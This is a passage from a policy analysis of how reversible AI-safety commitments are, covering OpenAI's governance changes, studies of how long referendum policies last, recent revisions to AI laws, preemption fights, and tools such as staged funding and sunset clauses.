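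In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit used its power over the company to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that it had lost confidence in his candour. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the largest investor. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to fire him lost their seats. The board had its legal powers throughout, but using them might have left it in charge of a company with hardly any employees.

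In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a further change. Its business would become a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The corporation would run everything, and the nonprofit would hold shares and pursue charitable work in areas such as health care and education. *The OpenAI Governance Transition* reports that part of a $40 billion investment by the Japanese firm SoftBank in 2025 depended on OpenAI making this change or a similar one.

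Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* reports that Elon Musk, civil society leaders, former employees and legal scholars opposed the plan. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, had the power to go to court. After talks with both, OpenAI (2025) announced in May 2025 that it would keep the nonprofit in control after all but remove the limits on investors' profits. In October, the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) confirmed that the state would not object to the revised plan.

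| Date | The nonprofit's power | Investors' returns |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | It is the whole organization | None |
| 2019 | Its board controls the company | Limited, to 100 times the investment in the first round |
| December 2024 (proposal) | It holds shares but has no control | No limit |
| October 2025 | It appoints the company's directors and can stop a release on safety grounds | No limit |

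Not For Private Gain, a group of critics, called the outcome a substantial improvement on the 2024 proposal in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), because the attorneys general had won 20 concessions. Directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders when they decide on safety and security. But the nonprofit gave up its right to govern artificial general intelligence once OpenAI had built it, which had been a central part of the original purpose. The two boards also share almost all their members, so the nonprofit's directors would mostly be dismissing themselves if they used their power to dismiss the company's directors.

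Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and donated to it, tried to undo the change in court. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports that he wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring. In May 2026 a jury took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed. A claim that someone has betrayed a charity's purpose must be brought within three years. Musk, who sued in 2024, said he had understood the full extent of the change only in 2023, but OpenAI argued that he should have known far earlier.

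The court never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Some months later, Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language review of the case, found that Musk had still not filed a formal appeal and that the remaining claims, mostly about competition, were going ahead alongside mediation. A time limit on suing is especially awkward when an organization changes gradually, because no single step may look serious enough to sue over until the deadline for the early ones has passed.

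Returning OpenAI to full nonprofit ownership has become very expensive. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit held 26% of the company in October 2025, a stake worth about $130 billion. That values the whole company at about $500 billion, so buying out everyone else would have cost about $370 billion, roughly 2,700 times the cash that donors had given. Schubert and Garfinkel define reversibility as one divided by the direct cost of return, so by their definition very little reversibility remains.

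In June 2026 OpenAI, then valued at $852 billion, filed confidential paperwork for an initial public offering. The company said the filing "gives us the option to go public sooner if that ends up being best" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). OpenAI could still withdraw the filing, but a listing would add many new owners with an interest in the current structure. In November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expected the company to be ready for a listing in 2027, according to Sostav's *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*.

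Outsiders had the most success while the restructuring was still a proposal. The attorneys general changed it substantially by threatening to object, whereas Musk tried to undo something investors had already paid for. But even the attorneys general didn't restore the 2019 arrangements, let alone those of 2015.

### A fund that closed, and the problem of famous cases

The Long-Term Future Fund, whose grantmaker doubted that anyone could be very confident of doing good, is closing much more quietly, without a lawsuit or buyout. EA Funds, which runs it, is starting a Transformative AI Fund with a new full-time team that will concentrate on technical AI safety and governance. The old fund had no shareholders to compensate and no product that customers relied on, so its managers could stop making grants. They can't recover the money grantees have already spent, however, and the new fund will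 support much of the same kind of work. Lewis might well count this as a death, while someone using Kaufman's test could see it as a reorganization.

A funder can't estimate from two cases how often safety organizations become impossible to reverse. People write about OpenAI because it grew so large, and that growth also made it hard to change. A small institute that ran out of money after two years would leave few traces, so a list of well-known cases will make organizations look harder to stop than they usually are. To estimate the rate, someone would need to list every AI safety organization that began in, say, 2015 and find out what happened to each, as Lewis did for federal agencies. Even a low rate might not be reassuring if the few organizations that nobody could stop had most of the influence.

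### What is left after an organization closes

Closing an organization ends its budget, its contracts and usually its name, but its people and ideas go elsewhere. Although Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, people still use the argument in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), which first circulated as one of the institute's working papers. That is good if the argument is valuable, but closing the institute wouldn't have withdrawn a harmful idea either.

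The same goes for OpenAI's staff. If OpenAI dissolved, most of them could probably find similar work within weeks, as their threat to move to Microsoft suggested. Some left years ago and founded Anthropic, including Dario Amodei, who had been Christiano's manager. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that Anthropic is now preparing its own listing, at a possible valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. OpenAI partly credited its own progress for the competition it faced in 2024. Some of that competition would have come anyway, since Google was already investing heavily in AI before OpenAI existed, but closing OpenAI today would not return the AI industry to how it was in 2015.

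This limits the value of an exit to the funder. In the licensing example, launching at once with an exit is better than waiting only if the exit undoes more than five eighths of the harm. Suppose the funder creates an advocacy institute to run the campaign. Closing the institute would stop the harm from its spending, but it wouldn't stop former staff from campaigning elsewhere or remove the opposition the institute had provoked. Launching at once would then be better only if spending accounted for more than five eighths of the harm. If the funder only wants the study, it can avoid most of this problem by paying an existing university group for six months of work, since that creates no new organization for anyone to defend.

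## How reversible are laws and public campaigns?

An institute closes when nobody will pay for it, but a law stays in force until someone changes it. If the funder's campaign succeeds and licensing turns out to be a mistake, both chambers of Congress would have to vote to repeal the law, and the president would normally have to sign the repeal. Some of the best evidence on how often lawmakers and voters reverse themselves comes from American state referendums.

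### What happens after a close vote

It is hard to measure how much difference passing a law makes decades later. Popular policies are more likely both to pass and to be in force later, so simply comparing policies that passed with policies that failed would exaggerate the effect of the vote.

Zach Freitas-Groff avoided this problem by studying close votes. A measure that won 50.5% of the vote had almost the same support as one that won 49.5%, and the weather on polling day could have changed either result. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design. They plot the later outcome against the share of the vote, fit one curve to the measures that failed and another to those that passed, and look for a jump at the threshold. If measures just above and below the threshold were otherwise alike, passing probably caused the jump.

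Freitas-Groff traced more than 800 state policies that had gone to referendums since 1900 and passed or failed by no more than 2.5 percentage points. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), passing a referendum made a policy more than 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that had passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had failed.

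Many of the measures that barely failed went on to pass within a few years or decades, but after that the gap between them and the measures that barely passed closed much more slowly. Freitas-Groff puts the half-life of a policy at about 50 years, whereas charities that fund campaigns often assume that a win brings a policy forward by only about five years.

Congress might behave differently from voters in a referendum, so evidence from referendums may not apply to a federal licensing law. Freitas-Groff did find a similar pattern in congressional legislation and foreign referendums, but those samples are smaller and cover fewer years.

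### Why laws outlast people's interest in them

The explanation that best fits the data is that attention fades. A policy usually reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then falls back to its normal level, and few people work to repeal the policy if it passed or to try again if it failed. Many policies are therefore in force, or not, for reasons unrelated to what voters want now. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that people come to like a policy once they have it, or that policies build up their own support.

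The policies didn't last just because they were too trivial for anyone to repeal. Neither Freitas-Groff's ratings of their importance nor official forecasts of their cost predicted how long a vote's effect lasted. Excluding policies that had arguably become obsolete made the effect larger.

Persistence was somewhat weaker for policies that directly affected more people or had more news coverage before the election. It may also be weaker when people can negotiate the terms. Bills that fail in Congress often pass later in a weaker form, and taxes show a similar pattern.

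These results should be applied to AI cautiously for other reasons too. The study covers few policies on any one subject, so it can't show whether technology laws are unusual. It also mostly covers close votes. In a simulation of measures with more than 55% support, the effect after a century was about a quarter smaller, because popular measures are more likely to pass eventually anyway. A policy can also remain in force after new technology has made it irrelevant, and this may happen sooner with AI than with most subjects.

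The funder's effect also depends on what other people would do. The 40-point figure is the effect of passing a measure that is already on the ballot and whose supporters may try again if it fails. Freitas-Groff estimates an effect of around 60 points for a successful campaign for a policy nobody else is pursuing, but this rests on the strong assumption that a first attempt matters as much as later ones. Licensing bills are already before Congress, so the lower figure is probably the better guide.

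Even so, the funder shouldn't count on repeal. Just over 20% of narrow winners were no longer in force after a century. If 40% of narrow winners did harm, as in the licensing example, then at most a little over half of the harmful policies were no longer in force. Even if each repeal undid all the harm, that would fall short of the five eighths needed for launching at once to be better than waiting.

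### Defeats are easier to reverse than victories

Narrow defeats were also fairly permanent, but less so than narrow victories. A century later, nearly two in five of the proposals that had narrowly failed were in force, while only about one in five of those that had narrowly passed were no longer in force.

Advocates often try again soon after losing. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) applied the same method to 1,640 local votes on paying to preserve open land, held in 1,031 American municipalities between 1988 and 2012. In the five years after a vote, places where the measure had narrowly failed held on average 0.47 more votes than places where it had narrowly passed, and approved 0.28 more measures. Most of the extra votes took place within a year. About half of second attempts succeeded.

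Gill and colleagues take this to mean that nearly half of the places that lose try again and more than a quarter eventually win. But the figures are differences between two groups, and a town that has just voted to buy land has less reason to hold another vote. The study also doesn't count how often towns reversed a successful vote, so it supports only the part about defeats in the comparison between defeats and victories.

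On average, conservation funding in places that lost the first vote never caught up with funding in places that won. Some of the land may also no longer have been available to conserve by the second vote.

Voters' refusals can last much longer than five years. Swiss men rejected votes for women in a national referendum in 1959 and accepted them only in 1971, too late for women to vote in any national election of the 1960s.

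This asymmetry is a reason for the funder to be more careful about helping to pass a law it is unsure of than about letting such a law fail. But most of the proposals that narrowly lost in Freitas-Groff's study were not in force a century later, so a funder that passes up a good opportunity shouldn't assume it will get another chance.

### Have AI laws been easier to change?

AI laws are too new to compare over decades, but lawmakers have already revised several of the best-known ones, often before their main duties took effect.

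| Law or bill | First decision | What had changed by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Adopted in 2024 | Lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk systems by a year or more, relaxed some rules and added others |
| Colorado's AI Act | Signed in 2024 | Lawmakers postponed it, then replaced it with a narrower law before it took effect |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | The state adopted a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025 |
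| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 | Lawmakers amended it in March 2026, before it took effect |

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties were to start in stages. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended it in July 2026, on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready and that compliance was more burdensome than expected. The duties for AI used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026. Companies must now take measures to help their staff understand AI well enough, but no longer have to ensure that they do.

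The same amendment made other parts of the Act stricter. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes new bans on systems that produce realistic intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material. The European AI Office can now carry out inspections and fine companies for each day they continue to break the rules. The rules for general-purpose models, the part of the Act closest to a licensing law for powerful AI, kept their original timetable.

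Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act excessive and the amendments mostly cosmetic, serving mainly to give the EU more time. The EU changed the dates within two years but left most of the Act's structure in place.

The postponement may be hard to reverse, because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin don't have to comply unless their makers significantly change them. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and have to comply eventually. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, as saying that a hiring system launched before December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". The article also reports concerns that companies will rush risky systems to market before the deadline.

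#### The American states

Colorado came closest to a full reversal. Its 2024 law would have required companies to assess and manage the risk of discrimination when AI influenced important decisions such as hiring and lending. Lawmakers postponed its start from February to June 2026 after failing to agree on amendments. In April, Elon Musk's xAI sued and the US Justice Department took its side, as Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* recounts. The state agreed to temporarily not enforce the law, and within three weeks the governor had signed a replacement.

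The new law, which takes effect in January 2027, relies more on telling people that AI is involved. National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) explains that companies must give notice before using AI in such a decision, provide information within 30 days if the outcome is bad for the person, and sometimes offer human review. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the law, says he was "maybe a little bit ahead" of his time in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

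Freitas-Groff found that failed proposals in Congress often pass later in a weaker form, and AI regulation in California followed the same pattern. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes and exposed them to lawsuits if they didn't. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

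New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to change it. The agreed changes included lower penalties and a new oversight office, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. It uses the same thresholds as California's law to decide which companies it covers. But companies must report incidents within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

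Future revisions could make the rules stricter. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that Hochul raised the possibility of requiring an AI "kill switch". If a funder supports a modest law because it seems easy to relax, the next government might extend it instead.

#### Quick to amend, slow to repeal

Lawmakers have changed these laws far faster than the referendum record might suggest, but the evidence is compatible because Freitas-Groff counted a policy as in force if some version of it was. By that test, the EU, Colorado and New York still have their AI laws, even though the terms have changed.

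If Congress passed a licensing law, it might well change the threshold of 10^25 operations within a couple of years, but it would be less likely to abolish licensing. This is reassuring if the funder mainly worries about a badly chosen threshold, but much less so if the worry is that large companies will capture the regulator, because changing the threshold wouldn't remove the regulator.

The early revisions also show little about whether lawmakers will correct a law that is doing harm. Colorado and New York changed their laws before anyone had to comply. The EU cited experience with the parts of its Act already in force, but it postponed the high-risk duties before seeing how they worked. Lawmakers were mostly responding to missing standards, lawsuits and the expected cost of compliance. These may be good reasons to revise a law, but they aren't evidence that the rules would have done more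 harm than good.

AI gets a great deal of attention now, and revision may slow when people lose interest. State lawmakers introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to an industry group's count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If Freitas-Groff is right about why policies last, whatever version of a law is in force when attention moves elsewhere could survive for decades. The well-known laws may also be unrepresentative, because publicity makes lawmakers more likely to revisit them.

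#### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress could also override state AI laws, which lawyers call preemption, but so far it has declined to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A second attempt at preemption, through the annual defence bill, failed that December.

President Trump then signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funding. The Federal Trade Commission later proposed a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as invalid wherever it conflicts with federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that, as of late November 2026, none of the main attempts to override state laws was a statute.

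Freitas-Groff mentions research that found executive orders are repealed even less often than the policies in the referendum data, although the next president can cancel an order alone, unlike a statute. The low repeal rate doesn't show how much difference an order makes, because a later president might have issued the same one anyway.

The bill closest to a national standard is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It keeps the safety and auditing rules from their earlier draft. Trahan's office said the Act would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

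In November Trahan proposed instead that the federal rules be a floor, which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. States could still tighten their rules, but could no longer relax them below the federal level. Whether an override loosens or tightens state rules therefore matters to a funder as much as its chance of passing. Obernolte and Trahan's original version would let Congress correct a state that had regulated too much, while the floor would help only if the state had regulated too little.

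### What a campaign leaves behind

A campaign can have lasting effects even if no law passes. Publicity usually fades when the spending stops, which makes part of a campaign reversible but also makes laws persistent.

Other effects can last longer because other people have reasons to keep them going. A political party that has taken a position on licensing may be reluctant to drop it. Companies that have hired lobbyists to fight one bill can use them against the next. Opponents can keep quoting campaigners long after the campaigners have changed their minds.

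#### Has AI safety become partisan?

As of late 2026 the two American parties have not split neatly for and against AI regulation, as the 99–1 vote shows most clearly. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* describes an alliance against overriding state laws, which included the Trump supporter Steve Bannon, Bernie Sanders, child-safety groups and AI safety advocates. The alliance held together because its members all opposed a ban on state rules with no strong federal alternative, but they might not agree on what a licensing law should contain.

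Members of both parties have since formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). At state level, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia has proposed a law that would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. He withdrew the bill earlier this year and plans to bring it back. He opposes broad federal preemption and warns that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

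The parties show some signs of dividing over AI, however. The main federal efforts to stop state regulation have come from Trump's administration and Republican leaders in Congress. Obernolte has not signed on to Trahan's changes to the FRONTIER Act, and Trahan may go ahead without him. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Parties have more reason to take opposite sides on an issue once it can win them votes.

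Schubert and Garfinkel's warning applies to presenting licensing as a Democratic cause, since a movement can join a party much more easily than it can leave one. The funder might be tempted to do so because Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate.

It would also be a poor way to get the law passed while Trump is president. If Trump vetoed the law and every member voted, overriding the veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if all the Democrats supported licensing, about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join them.

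#### The example of climate policy

Climate policy shows how far an issue can divide the parties. In 2008 both major presidential candidates supported capping carbon emissions and letting companies trade permits. The next year a bill to do this passed the House with only eight Republican votes and died in the Senate. In 2022 Democrats passed large subsidies for clean energy with no Republican votes. In 2025 Republicans ended many of those subsidies early, in the same budget bill from which senators had removed the moratorium on state AI laws.

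Climate campaigners didn't necessarily cause this division. Oil and coal companies had their own reasons to fight the policies, and the parties were moving apart on many other issues. The history is therefore weak evidence that a campaign for AI licensing would split the parties. It is better evidence that such a split may last, since American climate policy was still changing with the party in power more than fifteen years later.

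Partisan laws are not necessarily attractive to a funder who values reversibility. The other party will probably repeal them, but it may remove good laws as readily as bad ones. Suppose the funder launches the licensing campaign now, at a 40% chance of harm, and any repeal comes soon enough to undo all of the law's effects. If Congress would repeal half of harmful laws and no good ones, launching is worth 44. If it would repeal half of both, launching is worth only 14, half of the original 28.

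The ability to undo a law adds value only if people are more likely to use it when the law is harmful. Partisan conflict could shorten the life of a licensing law without making Congress any more likely to learn from experience. It could also make Congress less willing to fix the law's details, because amending a law requires some cooperation and repealing it may not.

#### Opponents with their own budgets

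The industry has also organized against AI regulation. Transformer reports that Nathan Leamer runs an organization financed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. President Trump endorsed overriding state AI laws shortly after Leamer visited the White House. Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman also helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that began in August 2025 with more than $100 million to spend on elections.

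The industry hasn't always won, despite its spending. Besides losing twice in Congress, it failed to stop a broad AI law in Connecticut in 2026, which the governor signed even though a trade group for technology companies had asked for a veto. Transformer argues that the industry wasted political capital by demanding that Congress block state laws without offering serious federal rules in return. It also notes that Leamer eventually endorsed a framework that would have seemed too broad six months earlier. So organized opponents can change their position, although they did so here because they were losing.

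It is hard to know how much of this opposition any one campaign creates, because companies would have had reason to lobby against costly rules even if safety advocates had run no advertisements. But the opponents' organizations can carry on even if the funder closes its own institute.

Even a small project can have effects that are hard to reverse. If the funder tried licensing in a single state, that state could repeal its law, but the repeal would not undo the national reaction. About seven weeks after Colorado replaced its AI law, the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comment on the statement that federal law could override laws like Colorado's. The Justice Department's task force can still sue other states. A funder who chooses a state pilot because it is easy to end should therefore consider the risk of provoking opponents elsewhere.

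#### Statements that end up in court

Public statements can have consequences that nobody wanted. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing progress so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, and that this would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

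The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several leading AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global slowdown. The signatories called for government action because they thought no company could safely slow down alone, but the plaintiffs cite their statement as an early sign of private coordination.

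The plaintiffs object to companies deciding together to slow down. They accept that each company may slow down by itself, and they don't dispute that AI is dangerous. Their lead lawyer warned that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between companies control its safety.

Amodei had foreseen the legal difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow some conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin the work. The lawsuit, though unintended, was therefore foreseeable.

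A lawsuit isn't proof of an illegal agreement, and a court might decide that several executives publicly supporting the same idea isn't a pact to restrict competition. But disowning their statements wouldn't undo what the executives have started, because lawyers could still quote them. Even an unsuccessful case could make companies more nervous about discussing safety with one another, which would be a serious problem if they need to coordinate in an emergency.

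The statements also drew political criticism. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. China Daily objected that a safety framework without China would not be global, and compared the proposal to a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). These reactions could be short-lived, but they could also make it easier for later opponents to describe safety proposals as a way for American companies to protect themselves from competition.

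The funder's licensing campaign carries less legal risk than a private agreement to slow down. American antitrust law generally protects people who jointly ask the government for a law, even if the law would limit competition. A licensing law would also bind every company without a deal among them. But the funder may want AI companies to back the campaign, since their support could persuade Congress that licensing is workable. If those companies also agreed with each other on how fast to develop models until the law passed, the protection for lobbying might not cover that agreement.

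## When should a large commitment have an exit, and when not?

Before spending anything, a funder who still wants the national licensing campaign can make it easier to undo. The exit could be written into the funder's grants, the charter of the organization that runs the campaign, or the law itself. Exits differ in what triggers them and who decides whether to use them.

### Ways to build in an exit

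The simplest way to give a large commitment an exit is to pay in stages. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) describes how venture capital investors do this with young technology companies. They provide part of the money, then decide whether to continue at dates fixed in advance or when the company misses a target. To get the next payment, the company has to reveal how it is doing, and it suffers if it has performed badly.

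In the earlier calculation, launching half of the licensing campaign now and deciding about the rest later was worth 38, compared with 28 for launching everything at once. The figure of 38 assumes that the funder would always stop a harmful campaign. If it never stops one, the staged plan is worth 25.2, because the second half is delayed and the funder doesn't use what it learned in the meantime. Launching in stages is better only if the funder would stop at least 22% of harmful campaigns.

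A stopping rule states in advance which result will end a project. In many large clinical trials, an independent committee reviews the data during the trial and advises the sponsor to stop if the treatment appears harmful. The funder could ask people outside the campaign to recommend ending it if, say, support for licensing among either party's voters fell by ten points. The funder would need to decide beforehand whether their advice is binding.

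More frequent checks raise the chance of stopping a good campaign by mistake. If each check independently has a 5% chance of doing so, ten checks together have about a 40% chance.

A time-limited organization closes on a set date unless its founders or funders extend it. This works best when the job has a natural end. Congress created the Resolution Trust Corporation in 1989 to deal with failed savings banks. The Cato Institute's *Sunrises without Sunsets* cites the corporation's closure at the end of 1995 as a rare case of an entire federal agency reaching its expiry date. Gersen notes that the Federal Energy Administration was due to end in June 1976, but that Congress extended it to December 1977. Before then, Congress folded the agency into the new, permanent Department of Energy. An institute that exists to pass one licensing bill could close as the Resolution Trust Corporation did more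 easily than an institute for "better AI policy", which will always have more work to do.

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A clause that only requires a review leaves the law in force if nobody acts on the findings. With a sunset clause, the law's supporters, rather than its opponents, have to win a vote to get their way. Renewing a federal law takes the same votes and presidential signature as repealing it.

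Many American states give laws and boards expiry dates and combine these with formal reviews. The Mercatus Center reports that the dates are typically four to twelve years apart, and that legislative staff or state auditors usually recommend whether to end, change or keep each one. In Texas, a 12-member commission reviews 140 agencies about once every 12 years, according to the Education Commission of the States' *State Information Request State Legislative Sunset Review Provisions*.

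The funder could also support a licensing law in a single state as a trial. That state's legislature would decide whether to end the trial, and other states would decide separately whether to copy the law.

### When is an uncertain law worth trying?

Parisi, Fon and Ghei (2004) point out in *The value of waiting in lawmaking* that passing a law resembles making an investment. Lawmakers can't recover the cost of passing it, they don't know how well it will work, and they can usually wait. A law that looks worthwhile today may therefore be worth postponing.

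Fagan and Khan, in *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, list four conditions that favour delay in Parisi and colleagues' model: the cost of lawmaking is sunk, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the rule will be more valuable later, and its immediate benefits are small. Licensing meets the first condition, but it fails the last if a dangerous release could happen soon. Parisi and colleagues also extend their model to cases where lawmakers can learn about a law by putting it into effect.

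Listokin (2008), in *Learning Through Policy Variation*, argues that lawmakers who can change course should sometimes choose a law that looks worse on average. In one example, the existing policy yields 50 a year. A new one costs 20 to introduce and has a 20% chance of yielding 120 a year and an 80% chance of yielding nothing, so its average yield is only 24 a year.

At an interest rate of 10%, keeping the old policy forever is worth 500. Trying the new one for a year, and going back if it fails, is worth about 584. The trial is worth more because lawmakers can drop a failure after one year and keep a success indefinitely. If they couldn't drop the new policy for four years, trying it would be worth only about 493, so they should keep the old one.

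Listokin also considers a new policy that nobody can ever reverse, with a 60% chance of success. If lawmakers will learn whether it works without adopting it, adopting it now is worth 700 and waiting a year is worth 874. But if either choice, including waiting, locks them in for four years, adopting the new policy now is worth 837 and keeping the old one is worth 775. This matters for licensing because Congress may not return to the subject whenever new evidence appears. If turning down a bill means waiting four years for another chance, waiting preserves less flexibility.

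Listokin thinks policies are generally more reversible than people assume, because what lawmakers can't recover is mainly the money and effort spent making the change. One reason to doubt this is that narrowly approved state policies last a long time, even after interest in them fades.

Listokin ranks constitutional amendments as the hardest rules to change, followed by statutes and then agency rules. If the funder is unsure about the threshold of 10^25 operations, the campaign could ask Congress to let an agency set it. The agency could then correct a bad threshold without a new statute, although it could also weaken a good one.

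#### Who gains from a trial?

A trial in one state can be worthwhile for the country even when it isn't for that state. Listokin gives the new policy only an 8% chance of success and keeps the other figures the same. A state that tries it can expect about 495, slightly less than the 500 from the old policy. A second state that waits and copies the policy only if it works can expect about 555. The average is 525, so the two states together do better if one goes first than if both keep the old policy.

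Each state would rather watch other states experiment than experiment itself. Listokin suggests that the federal government should often give states grants to experiment instead of overriding their laws. Politicians have another reason not to experiment, because voters may punish them for a failed experiment even if it taught people a lot. Politicians may also describe a favour to a special interest as an experiment.

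Random assignment gives a better comparison than two states that happen to have different laws. *Randomizing Law*, by Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin, proposes assigning people or firms to different legal rules at random, as researchers do with patients in a drug trial. A licensing office could choose at random which mid-sized models get a full review and which get a short one. Comparing the two groups would show how much delay a full review causes and how many faults it finds, but not whether licences prevent a catastrophe that would be rare in either group.

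#### What a temporary law adds

Gersen sees temporary laws as decisions made in stages and thinks they are especially suited to newly recognized risks. The public often overestimates such risks, and politicians find it hard to do nothing. A temporary law lets them act without making an overreaction permanent. Lobbyists also have more reason to be truthful if they know they will need the same legislators when the law comes up for renewal.

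A sunset clause could weaken or strengthen companies' incentive to capture a regulator. Suppose capture brings a company the same gain every year, and the company values each year's gain at 95% of the previous year's. Five years of capture are then worth only 23% as much as permanent capture, so the company has less reason to pay for it. But a law that expires every five years also gives companies a reason to keep lobbying, and Gersen points out that a series of short deals could bring legislators more from interest groups in total than one long deal.

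Gersen also admits two weaknesses. Legislators may examine a law less carefully because it is temporary. And if they were probably right the first time, renewal adds little information and gives opponents another chance to end a good law.

*Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) considers the risk that an industry becomes too powerful to regulate while officials are still gathering evidence. It proposes experimental rules for technologies such as self-driving cars, and moratoria that protect the public and preserve the political opportunity to regulate for longer. An AI equivalent would be a pause on the largest models during a licensing trial. The pause could prevent an irreversible release, but it would be a much larger intervention than the trial it was meant to support.

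### Do sunset clauses lead to real reviews?

Congress has sometimes used the exit that a sunset clause provides and sometimes declined it. It let a federal ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004, after ten years. In March 2006 it renewed most of the expiring surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the September 2001 attacks. We need to look beyond famous cases to learn whether sunset clauses generally lead to a real choice.

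About 13% of the state agencies that came up for sunset review between 1976 and 1989 closed, according to *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law?*. In most states, the agencies that closed were mainly minor ones. Gersen quotes the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's guess that, even without the reviews, legislators would have repealed the few trivial rules that disappeared.

The number of closures understates the effect, because a review can also change an agency that survives. According to the article on Texas, killing a proposal is usually much easier than passing one, so agencies and their allies can block reform in committee. An expiry date reverses this advantage, because the agency then needs a bill to pass in order to survive, and it gives critics a chance to raise problems the agency would rather avoid.

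The effect of sunset reviews may wear off, however. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* suggests that early reviews eliminated agencies of little value, but the remaining agencies then learned how to survive and the process became routine.

A statistical study covering 1963 to 2022 reached more favourable conclusions. According to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*, which describes this work by one of the institute's own researchers, agency reviews raised a state's income per person by 27% to 60% over time. A gain that large is hard to believe, since few reviews led to closures and most of the agencies closed were minor. The method seems more likely to have picked up other differences between states. The study's account of Tennessee is more useful to a funder. New rules there expire within a year unless legislators renew them, so legislators cannot keep a rule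 by doing nothing.

Sobel and Dove (2016) compared all fifty states and found that sunset provisions were the most effective kind of review for reducing the amount of regulation. This is not evidence that the rules states dropped were the harmful ones.

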